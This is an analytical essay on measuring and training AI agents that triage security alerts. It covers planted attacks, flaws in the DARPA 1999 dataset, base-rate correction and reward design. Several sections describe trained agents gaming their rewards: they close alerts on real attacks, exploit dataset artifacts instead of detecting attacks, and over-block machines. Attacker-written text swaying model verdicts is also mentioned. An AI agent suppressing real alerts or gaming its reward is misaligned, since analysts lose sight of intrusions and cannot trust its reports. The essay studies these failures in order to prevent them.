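*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, offers some evidence that analysts think for themselves. They disagreed with the assistant on seven tickets and caught a web address that it had invented. In all seven disagreements, however, the assistant had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. One of these alerts included a reference link about a known malware sample, which misled the assistant. This fits Bono's finding that analysts are better at resisting an agent's false alarms than its false reassurance.

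To hide the agent's verdict from analysts, the SOC should mix audited closures with newly escalated alerts. If the closures arrive in a separate queue, analysts will know that the agent considered them harmless. Adding staged attacks to the mixed queue could show how often the analysts themselves miss an attack.

Analysts' past verdicts can also influence the agent. Elastic, a software company, describes a triage agent that looks up how analysts closed cases from the same detection rule over the previous 30 days. If 48 of 50 were false positives, the agent treats that as important context. This history is useful when the analysts reached their verdicts independently. If they had accepted the agent's earlier reassurances, the agent would be using its own past mistakes as evidence.

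### What containment conceals

An audit can establish whether a contained laptop had an intruder on it, but not what the intruder would have done next. The value of containment is

benefit = harm if the laptop stays connected − harm if the agent isolates it

The second term includes the disruption to the employee. Defenders observe only one of the two terms, just as a court that jails a defendant can't observe what the defendant would have done if released. Isolation can also make it harder to tell whether there was an attack. For example, a machine with the compromised 3CX application would never have made the malware's delayed connection to GitHub if it had been isolated on its second day.

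Random selection is much harder to justify for containment than for closures. Auditing a random closure takes an analyst ten minutes, but testing containment the same way means leaving a randomly chosen suspect machine connected. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Defenders might accept a random choice for unimportant machines where the evidence is evenly balanced, but the results would apply only to similar machines.

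Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which needs no new experiment. It uses the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. The method starts with the defendants the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. A model then picks the riskiest of them to jail until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. Finally, the method compares the failure rate among those the model would still release with the stricter judge's failure rate.

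A company with several response teams could do the same with the team that isolates the fewest machines. The company could check which of the machines this team left connected the agent would have isolated, and how many of those caused no harm. The comparison is fair only if incidents are assigned to teams roughly at random. It also becomes unreliable when an intruder moves from one machine to another, because the harm then depends on the decisions about both. It can't show whether the agent would be right to leave a machine connected when this team isolated it.

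## Planting attacks to create an answer key

Random audits of closed alerts take so long because real attacks are rare. Defenders can avoid the search by carrying out attacks themselves. Suppose the company's own testers steal a session and make the 3:12 login from a laptop they control. They know the login is an attack before the agent sees the alert, so a program can score the agent's verdict immediately. The team can repeat the test whenever the agent changes. Canale proposes running fresh simulated attacks every night to check that detection still works.

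Planting attacks also requires far fewer cases than random auditing. If an agent catches all of 30 planted attacks, its miss rate is below 10% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. At the supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied, it would take about 390,000 random audits to get a comparable result. But the 30 planted attacks are evidence only about similar attacks, while random audits cover whatever real intruders did.

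Testers know which commands they ran and when, but an answer key must also identify the log records those commands produced. One command may leave records in three systems. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a way to trace any alert back to the simulated probe that triggered it.

An alarm that matches a planted attack only in time and target may be a coincidence. The 1999 DARPA evaluation credited a detector with an attack if an alarm named one of the targets within 60 seconds of any part of the attack. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) applied this rule to SPADE, a detector that reads only packets that open a connection. In one setting, SPADE got credit for six attacks, but five of them had produced no such packets, so those detections were probably coincidences. A policy trained under this rule could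 earn reward by raising alarms on frequently attacked machines without any evidence of an attack.

### Recorded, simulated and live attacks

| | Recorded dataset | Simulator | Live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Researchers stage them once and save the logs | Software generates new ones on demand | Testers attack a working network |
| Everything else | Usually presumed harmless | Harmless by construction | Unknown, and may include real attacks |
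| Main weakness | A policy can memorize it | The simulated world may differ from a real one | Testers can stage only a few attacks and must avoid damage |

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* describes five weeks of recorded data. The first and third weeks contain no attacks, so that developers of anomaly detectors can use them to learn what normal traffic looks like. The second week contains 43 labeled attacks for development, and the last two contain 201 for testing. Because the data never changes, teams can compare their detectors on identical events. But a policy that trains on it for thousands of steps will encounter the same few attacks repeatedly.

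A simulator can keep producing new planted attacks. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) describes a synthetic benchmark where agents look for an insider threat in a 51-day stream of records, seven days at a time. Canale's simulator also allows a comparison that a SOC can't make on its own network. It can generate the same company twice, once with an added element such as a service launch and once without, while keeping every other event identical. If a detector behaves differently in the two versions, the addition must be the cause.

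*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from a workshop of 25 specialists who build or use such simulators. It warns that an agent may learn quirks of the simulator, perform very well inside it and then behave unpredictably on a real network. It also warns that defenders trained against simple or predictable attackers are likely to be brittle.

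Staging attacks on a live network provides a realistic background, but testers have labels only for the planted events. If the agent escalates something else, they can't tell whether it is a false alarm or a real intruder. Live tests therefore measure recall, and the SOC still has to investigate the other escalations to measure precision.

Planted attacks can also greatly outnumber real ones. If testers had staged one attack a day at the supercomputing center, they would have staged nearly 600 over the 19 months in which the center recorded three successful real attacks. A policy trained on those labels would benefit from learning to recognize the testers' laptops, favorite tools and working hours. Testers can make this harder by varying all three, but they still have to stop short of real damage, and an agent could learn to recognize that difference too.

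### Weapons projected into real baggage

Airports test X-ray screeners with a similar system called threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The machine shows that the image was artificial if the screener reports a threat, and reports a miss if the screener passes the bag. The airport can then estimate how many threats each screener catches among real bags, even though real bombs almost never appear.

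The projected images also give screeners something to find, which matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later ran experiments with images of baggage and attributed much of the increase to a change of threshold. People who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, so they also raise fewer false alarms. Short periods of frequent targets, with feedback, helped them return to a better threshold.

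Planted attacks could help SOC analysts in the same way, especially those who audit closures and almost never find anything. A language model is different because its weights don't change while it works. A month of harmless alerts won't make it less likely to escalate unless it has access to those records, as Elastic's triage agent does when it looks up how analysts closed earlier cases. Without them, its estimate of how often attacks occur comes from training, where attacks are usually common, so it is more likely to raise too many alarms than too few.

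Projected images could have a flaw that also affects planted attacks. If the added weapon is slightly too bright or its edges are too sharp, screeners can learn to spot the projection instead of the weapon.

### Clues that gave the DARPA attacks away

Mahoney and Chan found many such clues in the 1999 DARPA data. To demonstrate the problem, they built a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It looked at one byte of each packet that opened a connection. It recorded the values that byte took during training, then raised an alarm at any new value during testing.

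The best version of the one-byte detector looked at the third byte of the sender's network address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official evaluation found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in traffic from a real university server, the same one-byte detector found no attacks.

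The detector had worked because the simulated network had very few visitors. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the attack-free weeks, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic. Attacks often came from new addresses, and harmless connections almost never did. Another clue was a counter in each packet that falls by one at every router. In many attack packets, it was one lower than in the background traffic, probably because the laboratory generated the two kinds of traffic on different machines.

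These clues are different from the verifier errors that Youden's J measures. When a policy flags a DARPA attack because the address is new, its verdict matches the answer key and should be rewarded. J can therefore be a perfect 1 throughout training while the policy learns nothing useful about attacks. On a real public web server, that policy would constantly flag new visitors. In the university traffic, more than half of the addresses first appeared in the second half of the recording.

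Mahoney and Chan proposed adding real traffic to the simulation to hide the clues. LERAD, one of their detectors, found 87 attacks in the original data but only 30 in the mixture. They judged that 56% of the 87 detections had a plausible basis in the attack, compared with 83% of the 30. But all the real traffic went to one server, so a learner could separate real from simulated traffic by destination, and the researchers had to adjust for this. The real traffic also contained at least 33 suspicious web requests. An answer key that marked all the real traffic as harmless would have penalized a policy for reporting them.

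Artifacts like these are easy to find. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, used a tool for exploring network traffic to find many of them, including the absence of damaged packets. They also found extreme variation over time, which could give a policy another shortcut if attacks were more common in some periods than others.

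McHugh criticized the simulated background traffic before Mahoney and Chan measured it. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic, some of it from badly written software that floods the network by accident. McHugh found no sign that Lincoln Laboratory had included such traffic, or had checked that detectors would raise as many false alarms on the simulation as on a real network. A policy trained on traffic this clean could learn to treat every malformed packet as an attack, and nothing in training would penalize it for doing so.

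The choice of targets was another weakness. In the 1998 test, 45 attacks targeted one machine and 40 more targeted two others. Apart from probes and scans, most of the simulated base's machines were never attacked. McHugh pointed out that a developer could reduce false alarms by watching only the targeted machines. A policy trained on this data would learn to do this on its own and close alerts on all the other machines without reading them.

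The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. The 1998 data included 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine and only 64 probes, even though probes were by far the most common attack reported at the time. A policy trained on this mix would learn that takeover attempts are almost twice as likely as probes, and would lean toward a takeover attempt when the evidence was ambiguous.

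McHugh's most fundamental objection was that the labels depended on what the person staging the attack intended. A tester can send a few connection requests that look exactly like ordinary traffic and label them a stealthy attack. No detector could recognize this attack from its content. A policy can earn the reward only by finding an accidental clue, such as an unusual address, so these labels train it to look for artifacts.

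Similar problems remain common in newer research. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues looked for ten pitfalls in 30 papers from leading security conferences, and every paper had at least three. One pitfall is data snooping, in which a system trains on information it wouldn't have in use. A policy could exploit this by memorizing an attack that also appears in the test. Another is sampling bias. If researchers collect harmless phone apps from one store and malicious ones from another, a classifier can learn to recognize the store.

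Canale's experiments include a similar case with Mac programs. Most of the malware was in "universal" files, which contain versions of a program for more than one type of processor. A classifier that read file headers had an area under the ROC curve of 0.999 in validation. When the malware was no longer in universal files, the area fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

### Canale's simulator and its shortcut audit

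Canale checked the simulated company for similar clues. The simulator generates 26 types of attack, from a stolen account to a service that suddenly copies large amounts of data, and the answer key identifies every event in each attack. It also generates harmless activity that resembles attacks, such as engineers responding to an emergency. This activity is labeled separately, so Canale can trace false alarms to their causes.

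The audit trained simple classifiers to distinguish attack events from harmless ones, giving each classifier only one kind of information.

| Information available to the classifier | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Identifiers, such as event and session numbers | 0.50 |
| Which fields are present | 0.61 |
| Timing | 0.63 |
| Content of the fields | 0.72 |

The identifiers separate the classes no better than chance. Content should separate them, because detectors are supposed to read it. The figures for timing and for which fields are present indicate small leaks. The audit is a useful minimum check, but it used only one simple type of classifier and tested each kind of information separately. A language model could combine weak clues and exploit them much more effectively, particularly when an attack contains many events.

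Comparisons with outside data also showed that the simulated employees were too similar to one another, although the ways in which computing jobs ended closely matched a public record from Google's data centers. On a scale where 0 means everyone is equally active, the employees scored 0.05, while the reference datasets scored between 0.25 and 0.70. Even slightly unusual behavior stands out in such a uniform group. When Canale made the employees more varied, the ranking of detection methods stayed the same.

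Unfamiliar attacks were a larger problem. Canale wrote 16 attack types before finalizing the detection rules and ten afterward. The tuned rules found 85% of attacks of the first 16 types but only 22% of attacks of the later ten types. Recall for tuned graph fusion, which passes risk between linked accounts and machines, fell from 97% to 30%. An agent rewarded only on familiar types could therefore keep improving in training without becoming much better at detecting new attacks.

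Some of this drop may reflect difficulty rather than novelty. Three of the ten later types involve bulk copying that shows up in only one log, and every method that stayed within the alert budget missed them. Canale then added a record of normal data volumes for each hour of the day, and the system found 29 of 39 such cases with no extra false alarms. But those types no longer fairly test how well the system handles surprises. Developers who keep adjusting an agent after seeing its results on reserved attacks will eventually need new attacks.

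The hardest test used 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a red team, a group of authorized attackers, had broken into accounts. The data contains 1.05 billion events, and Canale scored 169 red-team cases. A method that flagged departures from each account's normal behavior found 37% of them but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. When limited to ten or even 100 false alarms a day, the systems detected red-team activity only once, in an alert whose evidence covered 19 of the 169 cases.

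In the LANL data, the red team's logins looked like millions of legitimate first-time logins to a machine, and there was no second kind of log to distinguish them. The simulator provides 35 kinds of logs and complete tables linking people to their devices. The LANL result therefore shows how much Canale's better results depend on good records, but not that the same methods would fail at a company that has them.

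### Searching raw Windows logs without hints

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) uses recordings of 106 attack procedures in an environment built for reinforcement learning. In each episode, an agent searches a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records by writing queries, and earns points by submitting the exact timestamps of malicious events. The simulator shifts the times and disguises the names of accounts and machines, so an agent can't succeed just by remembering those details from the public recordings. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, agents received a threat briefing and could make 50 queries, but didn't know how many malicious events there were.

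Chona and colleagues tested five models on 26 simulated campaigns. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of malicious events, and no model found all of them in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half the malicious events for every attack tactic, such as stealing credentials or moving between machines. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level on five of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none. Newer models have replaced all five and may do much better.

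The score counts events rather than attacks, so an agent that found one event in every attack could score very low, even though one event may be enough for an analyst to start an investigation. Still, the results are far below the 93.9% of points that Claude Opus 4.8 earned in Kassianik and colleagues' test, where questions guided the agent's search. The models and attacks also differ, so the lack of guiding questions may explain only part of the gap.

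This benchmark's answer key would be a problem if developers used the benchmark for training, because the key comes from Sigma rules, which are detection rules in a widely used open format. An attack step that no rule matches earns no points. A policy could get a perfect score by learning to reproduce the rules, which a SOC can already run at almost no cost. If testers instead recorded which events their own commands caused, they could reward an agent for finding steps that existing rules miss.

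Every campaign also contains an attack. A policy trained only on these campaigns would learn that there is always an attack to find, and would have no incentive to report that a database was clean.

### Correcting for too many attacks

Training needs plenty of attacks, and Canale's simulated company supplies about 35 a day, or one per person every six days. In a two-day test, 65 of the 114 alerts that reached the triage stage were attacks. A model trained on that mix would learn that most alerts are attacks, when perhaps one in 1,000 would be at a real company.

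Developers can correct a model's probabilities for this change. The correction uses odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability that the item is harmless, so a probability of 0.95 means odds of 19. By Bayes' theorem, the odds are the product of two parts: the odds before anyone looks at the evidence, and the strength of the evidence. If attacks and harmless alerts look the same in training and in use, only the first part changes, so

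odds in use = odds in training × (s / (1 − s)) / (t / (1 − t))

Here t is the share of attacks among the alerts in training, and s is their share in use. Elkan gives an equivalent formula.

Suppose t is 65/114, or 57%, and s is 1 in 1,000. The initial odds of an attack are then 65/49, or 1.33, in training and 1/999, or 0.001, in use. If the model gives an alert a 95% chance of being an attack, which is odds of 19, the corrected odds are 19 × 0.001 / 1.33, or about 0.014, which is a probability of 1.4%.

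| Model's probability | Corrected probability | Escalate if a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms? | Escalate if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08% | No | No |
| 95% | 1.4% | No | Yes |
| 99% | 7% | No | Yes |
| 99.9% | 43% | Yes | Yes |

The correction requires accurate probabilities, especially near 100%. Raising the model's probability from 99% to 99.9% raises the corrected probability from 7% to 43%. Developers would need thousands of alerts with scores in that range to check whether 99.9% means 999 attacks in 1,000. For Canale's small models, whose confidence output is always 90%, the formula would always give 0.7%. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, then calibrating it on alerts kept out of training, but didn't test this.

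The formula also leaves the order of the alerts unchanged, so a harmless alert that ranked above a real one before the correction still does afterward. The correction can improve the choice of threshold, but an agent that ranks alerts badly will still find few attacks within a fixed alert budget.

Developers also have to know s, which is hard to measure when attacks are rare. One method, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described in 2002, estimates it from the model's outputs on unlabeled data. A simpler version uses the share of alerts that the model flags:

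s = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the model has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one alert in 1,000 is an attack. It will flag 1.09% of alerts, and the formula will estimate s correctly. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1.1% without anyone noticing, the model will flag 1.19%, and the estimate of s will more than double. This method can't distinguish a small increase in false alarms from a doubling of attacks.

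New attack types are a more serious problem for the correction, which assumes that attacks look the same in training and in use. Suppose the model has never seen a certain type of attack and gives only a 30% probability that the alert is real. Even with the right base rate, the correction lowers this to 0.03%, so the agent becomes more confident in its mistake and closes the alert even if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

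Finally, the correction adjusts the agent's final probability but not the search that led to it. An agent trained only on databases that contain attacks may keep searching until it finds something that looks suspicious, then build its case around that. Adjusting the probability afterward won't recover the time it spent or the evidence it ignored. To learn when to stop, the agent needs training cases without attacks, and those cases need reliable labels too.

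## Closing real alerts to earn reward

An agent trained on cases without attacks learns to close harmless alerts, but it may also learn to close real ones. Alert suppression means raising a score by making alerts disappear, including alerts on real attacks. If an agent closes the 3:12 alert, the queue gets shorter and many of the figures SOCs use to judge their work improve, whether or not the visitor was a thief.

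| Way to remove alerts | Measures that improve | Attacks that can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Close them | False alarms per day, time to close, cases closed per analyst | Those that left no other alert |
| Raise a detection threshold | False alarms per day, precision | Those with faint traces |
| Write exceptions for particular accounts or machines | False alarms per rule | Those that use the excepted accounts or machines |
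| Merge alerts into cases | Number of open cases | Those grouped with harmless activity |
| Stop collecting a log | Alerts per day, storage costs | Those visible only in that log |

SOCs do all of these things for good reasons, so a developer can't just forbid them. In Canale's simulated company, one set of correlation rules found 69% of attacks but raised 4,310 false alarms a day. Adding exceptions for accounts and machines that kept setting off the same rules cut false alarms to 62 a day and recall to 60%. Most SOCs would welcome that trade. A higher threshold, set in advance to stay within ten false alarms a day, then cut false alarms to 0.4 a day and recall to 43%. A reward for fewer false alarms would favor both steps, even though the second removed far fewer false alarms and lost almost twice as much recall.

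A reward for lower log volume would have the same problem, because it wouldn't distinguish logs that detection depends on from other logs. When Canale removed the logs of running programs and network traffic, the recall of one detection method fell from 72% to 28%. Removing traces and performance metrics, which made up 14% of the log volume, had no measurable effect.

It is also hard to tell from the size of the queue whether alerts were merged well. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) studies systems that combine alerts into a risk score for each user or machine, and warns that SOCs adopting them without systematic evaluation may miss more real alerts.

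Rewarding speed can be just as misleading. In one of Canale's simulations, people who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. A system that acted on a language model's verdicts contained only 17, but its median was 8.9 minutes because the attacks it never contained don't count toward the median.

Suppressing some alerts can also lead to later ones being suppressed. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes systems that use triage results to adjust detection rules and thresholds, and warns of "suppression drift" and blind spots that attackers control. For example, if an agent wrongly closes alerts on a stolen account, those closures could lead to an exception that hides the thief's next login.

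### Attacks lost before any training

Language models close many real alerts even when nobody has trained them to. Canale gave two Google models the alerts from a simulated two-day run in which the detection stage had found 39 of 73 attacks. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and machines involved, then returned a verdict of "malicious", "benign" or "needs review". A "benign" verdict with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

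| Triage by | False alarms per day | Attack alerts closed, of 59 | Detected attacks lost, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 (31%) |

An attack counts as lost when no alert on it remains. Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, which would look excellent on a SOC's dashboard.

Tsegai and colleagues found a similar weakness in four of the five common agent designs they tested. These agents retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, although they made about the same number of searches. Asking an agent to check its own work led to more errors. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Text written by attackers can also sway a model's verdicts.

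### A reward that favors closing below 40%

Canale then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 1,208 alerts from ten simulated runs. Attacks triggered 57% of the alerts. The model first learned to imitate correct answers through supervised training, then went through GRPO, with eight responses to each of 320 alerts. The labels came from the simulator's answer key, so no judge model was needed.

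| Verdict | Alert is an attack | Alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

Smaller terms rewarded the model for citing events from the attack and penalized it for citing events that weren't in the evidence. Leaving these aside, suppose an alert has probability p of being an attack. The expected rewards for closing it and for asking for review are

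closing = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

review = (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p

Closing an alert earns more reward whenever 1 − 2p is greater than 0.5p, or p is below 0.4. An agent that maximizes this reward closes an alert that has a 39% chance of being a real attack.

The reward also gives the agent little reason to answer "needs review". Answering "malicious" has an expected reward of 1.5p − 0.5, which is higher than the reward for review when p is above 0.5. Review is therefore the best answer only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5.

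This reward makes a miss only one and a half times as bad as a needless review, which gives a cost threshold of 40%. To lower it to 0.1%, Canale would have had to raise the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 998.5.

### Six training runs

Canale left ten attack types out of training to test how the model handled unfamiliar attacks. Four of them produced a total of 83 alerts that reached the triage stage. Each GRPO run started from the model after one round of supervised training. The table shows the share of alerts that each model closed.

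| Training | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one round | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
| Supervised, two rounds | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
| GRPO, run 1 | 33.5% | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| GRPO, run 2 | 14.1% | 56.6% | 95.0% |
| GRPO, run 3 | 17.1% | 67.5% | 94.3% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 17.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% |
| GRPO, run 2 with a fivefold penalty for closing attacks | 13.5% | 43.4% | 96.2% |
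| GRPO, run 3 with a fivefold penalty for closing attacks | 17.6% | 69.9% | 96.2% |

All six GRPO runs increased wrongful closures of both familiar and unfamiliar attacks. A second round of supervised training reduced both, with almost no change in the share of false alarms closed.

When training included every attack type, GRPO instead lowered wrongful closures on new simulated runs from 26.9% to 15.6%. Canale also placed these models at the end of a complete detection system, where 25 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict. The supervised model lost 15 of them and the GRPO model lost four. Both results are encouraging, but they come from the same pair of models, so they amount to one successful training run.

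Canale suggests that GRPO may pull a model toward the rate of closing alerts that the reward favors. A model that initially closes more alerts than this would become more cautious, and one that closes fewer would become less cautious. The model would miss unfamiliar attacks most often, because it gives them the lowest probability of being real. Canale calls this a hypothesis and can't test it directly, because the trained models state a confidence of 0.9 on every answer.

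The incentive doesn't fully explain run 1. On the test alerts, the trained model closed 15 more false alarms than its starting model and 39 more alerts on familiar attacks. Closing a false alarm gains at most 1.5 points over another verdict, so the 15 extra closures gained at most 22.5 points. Closing an attack loses at least 1.5 points, so the other 39 lost at least 58.5. The extra closures therefore lost more reward than they gained, even before counting the unfamiliar attacks. A policy that had learned to maximize this reward would have avoided most of them.

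Chance may have played a large part. After supervised training, the model's eight answers to an alert usually earned the same reward, so only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers in each run affected the model, and run 1 had the fewest. If most of those groups came from harmless alerts, nearly every update would have encouraged closing.

The evidence on unfamiliar attacks is also limited, because all six runs started from the same supervised model and 56 of the 83 alerts came from one type of attack, the use of emergency access when there is no emergency. The experiment shows that a triage model can become more dangerous even when the reward uses correct labels and penalizes closing real alerts. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether larger models behave the same way.

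### Why a fivefold penalty had mixed effects

Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 for closing an attack lowers the theoretical threshold from 40% to about 15%. If the incentive caused the wrongful closures, they should have become less common. On unfamiliar attacks, the rate of wrongful closures fell from 56.6% to 43.4% in run 2 but rose from 67.5% to 69.9% in run 3.

Part of the reason is that GRPO's rescaling can cancel the size of a penalty. If one of eight responses to a real attack closes the alert and the other seven ask for review, the closure's relative score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 5. (Canale's figure is −2.47 because it uses the sample standard deviation.) *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the same holds for any reward with only two values.

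The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains at least three different rewards, for example when one response closes the alert, three ask for review and four answer "malicious".

| Response | Relative score, penalty of 1 | Relative score, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | −2.46 | −2.63 |
| Needs review | −0.10 | +0.23 |
| Malicious | +0.69 | +0.49 |

The larger penalty hardly changes the score for closing. Its main effect is on "needs review", which training now encourages instead of slightly discouraging.

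Rescaling also raises the 40% threshold to 50% when all the responses are closures or requests for review, because GRPO then favors whichever response is right for most of the alerts that the policy can't tell apart. The original calculation therefore makes the reward look slightly safer than it was.

Under Dr. GRPO, the closure in the first example would score −1.31 with the original penalty and −4.81 with the larger one. Repeating Canale's experiment with Dr. GRPO would test the larger penalty more fairly. Canale proposes changing which verdict earns more reward, since GRPO preserves the order of the rewards.

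### Other attempts to train triage agents

The best independent evidence comes from comparisons in *REFINE* on alerts from a real company's SOC. Two existing methods, GEPA and ACE, repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to make its verdicts more accurate. Both raised accuracy on later alerts of all four kinds. GEPA lowered recall on all four, while ACE lowered it on two, left it unchanged on one and raised it on one. On alerts about suspicious programs, the original agent caught 77% of threats, compared with 49% after GEPA and 58% after ACE. Neither method changes the model's weights, so GRPO and its scaling can't be responsible for the lower recall. A goal that lets an agent trade missed attacks for fewer false alarms seems to be enough to cause it. But the labels are analysts' own decisions, so the figures measure agreement with those analysts.

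Ghifiardi and Rachman gave attack coverage a weight of 0.6 in their reward, with 0.2 each for speed and avoiding false alarms. Their policy's 32 highest-ranked groups contained no harmless alerts, but its area under the ROC curve across all alerts was 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. They regard that area as the wrong test because they hadn't trained the policy on the two-way label. But the share of selected alerts that are harmless isn't enough on its own either, because it doesn't count the attacks the policy failed to select.

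*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts a little for each investigative step. The agent escalates only alerts above a strict confidence level and files the rest in an archive, where human review is optional. The step penalty discourages endless searching, but it also discourages the agent from looking further before closing an alert. A safeguard sends an alert to a human when the policy is very uncertain, but this doesn't help when the policy is confident and wrong.

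*I2C-GRPO* (Zloof, Shuster and colleagues, 2026) removes the direct incentive to close alerts by rewarding the agent's questions instead of its verdict. For each stage of an investigation, a panel of language models lists the findings worth looking for and ranks them by importance. The agent earns reward when its next question targets those findings, with a bonus for continuing to ask questions.

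The agent was trained on one set of staged attacks from 2000 and had the best F1 score on all five test sets. On the infiltration alerts, a full investigation with follow-up questions and a second agent's review raised recall from 43.5% to 65.5%, but the agent still missed about a third of the attacks. The reward can also give credit for unsupported claims. Because it assigns no weight to missed attacks or false alarms, developers can't use it to choose how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed attack.

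### Counting lost attacks

Canale's first remedy is to count the attacks that disappear from the analysts' queue. The number of closed alerts can be a poor measure of this. In the complete detection system, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, yet no attack disappeared from the queue in the first three simulated runs, because each attack had another alert that stayed open.

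This measure depends on each attack producing several alerts and on analysts reading the ones that remain. If a SOC merges all the alerts on an attack into one case, a single wrong closure removes them all. The measure also requires knowing which alerts were real, which on a live network means planting attacks or auditing closed alerts.

Developers should test the agent on attack types it never saw in training and repeat the training several times, because results can vary widely between runs. GRPO raised wrongful closures of unfamiliar attacks by seven percentage points in one run and by nearly fifty in another.

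### Fixed limits on closing

A fixed rule can prevent the model from closing some alerts. In Canale's complete system, alerts on rare, severe signals go straight to analysts, as do alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model may close the others only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated runs, the detection stage found 127 attacks. The rule sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of the model's answer, so a model that closed every alert it could would have missed at most 25.

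| Model behind the rule | Attacks lost, of 25 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Small model, one supervised round | 15 | 2.2 |
| Small model, one supervised round and GRPO | 4 | 7.5 |
| Small model, two supervised rounds | 0 | 10.2 |

Gemini 4 did less well on three new runs, where it missed four of 23 attacks. The confidence requirement also did not restrain the small models, which always output a confidence of 0.9. Only the limits based on risk and severity kept them from closing alerts about real attacks.

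Better detection before triage mattered more than the rule. In one simulated run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when its alerts came from a simpler detection method and 67% in the complete system, with the same number of false alarms. No rule on closing alerts can help with attacks that never raise one. Over the first three runs, the complete system detected only 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale hadn't used to tune it. Canale suggests, but hasn't tested, another rule that would stop the model from closing alerts whose signals were absent from its training data.

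*REFINE* applies its limit while improving the agent's instructions. It accepts only instructions that catch every known threat in a set of 100 past alerts. If no instructions qualify, it sends all alerts to people. *REFINE* argues against penalizing misses instead, because one edit to the instructions can change recall abruptly, which makes the right penalty impossible to set. On later alerts, recall stayed at 100% for three of the four kinds of alert and fell to 81% for the fourth. For one kind, the 100 past alerts included only eight threats, and catching all eight is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 31%.

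A limit on errors also needs a minimum amount of useful work. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, studies systems that name the type of attack behind an alert or leave the decision to an analyst. The share of all alerts that such a system gets wrong is

wrong decisions = share of alerts decided × error rate among those decisions

A system that never decides anything makes no wrong decisions, so it satisfies any limit on errors. Li found one classifier that met its target this way, although 20 further training runs didn't reproduce the result. Li therefore requires a minimum share of automated decisions along with the limit on errors.

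The same requirement would suit closures. On later alerts about stolen password hashes, the agent caught every threat using *REFINE*'s instructions, but its overall accuracy of 54% implies that it closed only about 47% of the harmless alerts. A SOC that required the agent to close at least half of the harmless alerts would have rejected those instructions.

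## Rewarding containment without rewarding over-blocking

Requiring a triage agent to close a minimum share of alerts stops it from escalating everything. An agent that can act on its own verdicts can score well in a more disruptive way, by isolating every odd laptop, resetting every odd account and blocking every odd domain. This over-blocking will stop real attackers, but also much of the company's work. Whether an agent learns to do it depends on how much the reward penalizes containment.

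### What a restored machine costs in CAGE 2

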